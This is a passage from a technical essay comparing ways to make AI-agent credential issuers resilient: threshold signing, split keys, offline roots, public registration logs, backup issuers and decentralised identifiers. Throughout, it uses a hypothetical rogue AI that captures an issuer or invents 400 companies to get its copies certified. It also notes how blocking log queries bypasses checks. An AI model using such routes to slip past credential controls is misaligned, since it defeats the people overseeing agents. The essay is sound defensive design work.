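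None of the 14 attacks covered the most important gap in confinement, though Nguyen and Husain acknowledge it. An intruder who captures the airline's CA can create 10,000 rogue agents in the airline's name, and all of them will pass the identity and certificate checks. Confinement still makes them easier to contain, because a shop can apply one spending limit to everything the airline has certified, or drop the airline without affecting anyone else's agents. But a rogue AI could also set up its own company with its own CA, so somebody has to decide which organisations may join, which creates a new trust list.

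### Requiring several issuers to agree

Another approach is to accept a credential only if several issuers have signed it. Suppose an agent needs signatures from any two of three issuers, and each issuer has a 1% chance of failing in a year. Two particular issuers fail while the third holds with a chance of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99. There are three such pairs, and all three issuers may also fail together:

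3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

That is more than 30 times better than a single issuer, but the calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If there is also a 0.5% chance of a shared cause that defeats all three issuers at once, the total rises to about 0.53%. Adding issuers hardly lowers this total. With four signatures required out of seven, independent failures would contribute only about 0.00003%, but the total would still be 0.5%.

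Requiring more signatures also makes it more likely that an offline issuer will block an honest agent. The last column of this table assumes that each issuer is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed from three issuers | Yearly chance of forgery, independent failures only | With the shared cause | Share of time when honest agents can't get a credential |
|---|---|---|---|
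| Any one | 2.97% | 3.46% | 0.0001% |
| Any two | 0.03% | 0.53% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 0.50% | 2.97% |

Two out of three is a reasonable compromise if the issuers are really separate. But they may rent servers from the same cloud company or use the same AI model to review applications. An invented company with convincing documents could deceive all three if they check the same business register.

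What each signer checks therefore matters. In CoSi, which *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) introduced, a large group of witnesses signs each statement an authority makes, so an attacker can't use a forged statement without first showing it to the witnesses. But *BlockPKI* (2018) argues that the witnesses don't repeat the authority's check of who controls a domain, so they will approve a false certificate if the authority was deceived. BlockPKI would have several CAs each make the full check from a different place on the internet. An attacker who diverts traffic near one CA would then probably fail to deceive the others. BlockPKI also includes a way to pay all the CAs, since each does the full check.

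Researchers proposed similar systems for websites years ago. One of them, ARPKI, requires at least two CAs and a public log server to take part in every certificate. According to *CertLedger* (2018), ARPKI's guarantee holds even if an attacker compromises all but one of these parties, but there is no way to detect fraud if they all collude. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* describes a practical drawback of ARPKI, which allows only one valid certificate per domain at a time. A later version lifts this limit but still makes domain owners contact several CAs to change their settings.

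That would be a burden for agents that renew their credentials every day. It would be less work to have two issuers approve each new operator and let one of them handle the renewals. In the hypothetical takeover, the rogue AI would then have needed a second issuer to approve each of its 400 invented companies.

### Splitting one signing key

Several parties can also share a single key, so that none of them ever holds all of it. A toy version hides the secret number 7 in the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Three parties each receive one point on the line, (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line from their points and find that *y* = 7 at *x* = 0. One point alone reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through that point can have any value at *x* = 0.

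In a real system, each party uses its share of the key to compute part of a signature, without putting the key back together. The parts combine into one signature that relying parties can check with one public key. *Coconut* (2018) uses this method for credentials. The user collects partial credentials from a minimum number of authorities and merges them, and nobody can forge the merged credential with fewer authorities. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) notes that this also protects against outages, since any large enough group of the issuers can continue without the rest.

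Split keys protect well against theft, but how well they prevent false signing depends on who holds the shares. *Decentralized Certificate Authorities* (2017) considers spreading the shares over several computers at one CA or over two independent CAs that check applicants separately. The first option would probably not have saved DigiNotar, where one administrator's password opened all the CA servers. With the second, an intruder would have to deceive or break into both companies. Attacks may be harder to investigate, though, because a merged signature, unlike separate signatures, generally doesn't show which parties took part.

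### Offline roots and key ceremonies

The best-known root key kept offline in a vault belongs to the domain name system (DNS). The key lets computers check that an answer about a domain name is genuine. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, uses it in filmed ceremonies about four times a year. To activate the key, staff need at least three of seven outside volunteers to come to the site and unlock the boxes that hold the necessary smartcards.

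Each ceremony produces signatures for months ahead, which leaves time to deal with mishaps. In February 2020 a ceremony took place several days late because staff could not open a safe, and the domain name system kept working.

An agent issuer with an offline root could recover from the theft of a working key without asking every service to install a new root. But the vault doesn't stop an intruder from using the working keys to sign false credentials. The issuer could also be captured if the people who attend the ceremony answer to the same management, which is why ICANN's use of outsiders matters more than the cameras.

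### Public logs of agent credentials

Website certificates appear in public logs, but most agent credentials don't. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a similar log for agents. A registration authority checks that the applicant controls a domain, then obtains an ordinary website certificate and a second certificate that names the exact version of the agent. The authority records every registration, renewal and revocation in a log that outsiders can search. Developers have to register again whenever they change the agent's code.

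GoDaddy, where Courtney works, already runs a registry of this kind. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* explains that each agent's page shows its certificates and a summary of the proof that the log contains it. GoDaddy's own public CA signs the website certificates.

A log would help the owner of shop.example notice an agent falsely registered under that name. It would do less against the 400 invented companies in the hypothetical takeover, because there would be no real owners to complain. Somebody would have to check the log for patterns, such as hundreds of new operators in a few days. The log would still be very useful for recovery, because investigators would have the outside copy of the registration dates they need.

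Courtney and colleagues identify two chokepoints in their design, the registration authority and the log. If an attacker steals the key that signs the log's summaries, every record in the log becomes untrustworthy. One organisation may also run both the authority and the log, and could then forge an entry with no independent check. They mainly propose publishing the log's summaries on a separate public ledger, which would prevent anyone from changing past entries unnoticed but wouldn't stop new false entries. Reid and colleagues suggest that each participant in a shared log also sign the record of its own agents' actions. A signature can't prove that an action happened, but it makes the record harder to disown.

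The draft also repeats the mistake browsers once made with revocation checks. If an agent can't reach the log, it may fall back on the certificate and DNS checks and record the downgrade, so an attacker can bypass the log check by blocking the query. An agent can carry a stored proof from the log to avoid the query, but that proof shows only that somebody registered the agent, not that the registration is still in force. For large payments, refusing the request until the log responds would be safer.

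### Backup issuers

A backup issuer is useful only if relying parties already trust it when the main issuer fails, but accepting both issuers all the time gives attackers two targets. Relying parties could instead store the backup's public key in advance and leave it inactive until several independent organisations announce the switch. The main issuer must have no control over that announcement.

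Replacing the DNS root key takes a lot of preparation. According to ICANN, it postponed the first replacement from 2017 to October 2018 because data showed that many network operators had not installed the new key. It allowed far more time for the second replacement. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists the new key's publication in January 2025 and the switch in October 2026, 21 months later. Between those dates, the new key also served as a spare that ICANN could have brought into use early in an emergency.

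A backup issuer for agent credentials needs a current list of checked operators as well as a key. To avoid the long wait for new checks in the hypothetical case, it would have to check all the operators beforehand and keep the list up to date, which somebody would have to fund every year. Regular drills would show whether the backup works. Operators could, for example, run their agents on its credentials alone for one day each quarter. If an agent stopped working, they could trace the failure to a missing registration or an outdated service while the main issuer was still there to help. The DigiCert customers who could not replace their certificates within a day in 2024 might have discovered the problem earlier through a similar drill.

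### What AgentDID and NANDA remove

Some researchers want to do without a central issuer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a "trustless" system in *AgentDID*. The agent's controller creates its own identifier from a pair of keys and records it on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. No company assigns the identifier or can take it away. The controller also keeps a separate administrative key for replacing the agent's everyday key if someone steals it.

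To check an agent, a second agent sends it a random number. The agent being checked signs the number together with credentials that describe, for example, its model and tools. The second agent looks up the right key on the blockchain and checks the signatures. It then sets a small task to test whether the agent is working properly, and can compare a hash of their conversation so far to confirm that both have the same record. In tests with up to 50 pairs of agents at once, the procedure took about 13.5 seconds, much of it spent waiting for the blockchain. This is slow for reading a web page but acceptable for opening an account. Recording an identifier took about 15 seconds and would have cost less than a dollar.

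Credentials still require a trusted issuer. An identifier proves only that the same key holder has come back, so somebody still has to confirm which model the agent runs. Each verifier keeps a list of issuers it trusts for this, and Xu and colleagues assume that these issuers act correctly. Their security proof therefore doesn't cover a compromised issuer, which could certify a rogue agent as a harmless one. *SoK: Trusting Self-Sovereign Identity* (2024) similarly argues that a service checking people's documents needs "human trust" that the issuer is entitled to make the claim, as a government is for driving licences. Verifiers also depend on the software that looks up identifiers, and a flaw in a widely used version could mislead many of them at once.

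NANDA, the index that *Beyond DNS* proposes, replaces the single registry with a "quilt" of linked registries, which companies, governments and industries each govern for themselves. Each agent's short index entry points to a longer signed document that lists its abilities and addresses. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that such federations have an advantage because relying parties can ban one organisation's registry without worldwide agreement. A cautious client can also demand two independent audits of an agent, which is a form of agreement between issuers.

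The design in *Beyond DNS* also relies on trusted authorities. The index signs its entries, so an intruder there could hide an agent or send visitors to the wrong document. An issuer authorised by NANDA or by an authority in its own field must sign each document, but *Beyond DNS* leaves open who may publish credentials on an agent's behalf and defers procedures for settling disputes to future work. Its proposed credentials last less than five minutes, which limits the use of a stolen one, but honest agents would also lose theirs within five minutes of an issuer going offline.

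*Vouchsafe* (2026) needs no shared infrastructure. Only someone who holds an identity's key can end that identity, by signing a final statement. If a thief copies the key, no one but the owner or the thief can revoke the identity, and anyone who hasn't received the final statement will keep accepting the thief. The thief can also end the identity to lock out its owner.

### The designs against four kinds of loss

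| Design | Stolen key | False signing | Capture | Lock-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement | Exposes one organisation's agents | Exposes one organisation's agents | Rogue agents can use that organisation's name | Affects one organisation |
| Two of three issuers | One key is not enough | Strong if each issuer makes its own checks | Withstands the capture of one issuer | Withstands the loss of one issuer |
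| Split key | One share is not enough | Weak if one system approves requests for all shares | Strong only if separate organisations hold the shares | Withstands the loss of some shares |
| Offline root | Protects the root but not the working keys | Little help | Little help unless outsiders must take part | Makes working keys easy to replace |
| Public log | Exposes forgeries if services insist on log entries | Exposes misuse of real names, but hardly invented ones | Leaves evidence unless the log's operator helps | No help |
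| Rehearsed backup | Speeds up recovery | Speeds up recovery | Helps if services can switch without the issuer's consent | Strong |
| AgentDID | Protects identifiers but not credential issuers' keys | No help | Each verifier has to drop the issuer | Identifiers survive, but credentials still need an issuer |
| NANDA | Limits damage to one part of the federation | Helps if clients demand two audits | Clients can drop one registry | Other registries keep working |

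Confinement, a public log and an offline root are cheap enough for almost any issuer, and they cover different weaknesses. Only requiring separate organisations to agree offers much protection while a compromised issuer still appears to be working normally. It is also the most expensive design to run, so it makes most sense for new operators and for credentials that can be used to move large sums.

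### The case for a central issuer

Defenders of central issuers can reply that one accountable body acts faster than a federation. Microsoft fixed the Entra flaw for all its customers within three days, and Mozilla blocked eMudhra's weak keys in Firefox within about three hours. In a federation like Nguyen and Husain's, each member keeps its own revocation list, so when one member fails, all the others have to act. That means seven members in a federation of eight and 999 in a federation of 1,000, and a rogue agent needs to find only one that is late.

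A central body can also afford specialists, has a reputation to lose, and can announce revocations more reliably. According to Reid and colleagues, one of the foundations of safe cooperation between organisations' agents is a shared identity system that every party can check.

The reply is convincing for software flaws and stolen keys, as long as the body notices them, but customers or outsiders often saw the signs before Microsoft and Okta did. It fails when the body itself is captured, because the people who could act quickly are then the attackers or answer to them. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a proposal that relies on a central revocation authority, states that if that authority is compromised or unreachable, nobody can cancel the credentials already in use.

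Separating the power to revoke from the power to issue would keep most of the speed. A central service that can only withdraw credentials would be of little use to a rogue AI that wants to get its copies admitted. An attacker could still use the service to lock out honest agents, so the service's first step against an agent should be reversible. Courtney and colleagues include parts of this in their draft. Independent monitors publish signed reports with evidence, and if enough of them agree, the registration authority checks the evidence and temporarily hides the agent from directories before any permanent revocation. A captured authority could ignore the reports, but because they are public, a bank or a cloud company could check the evidence itself and refuse the agent.
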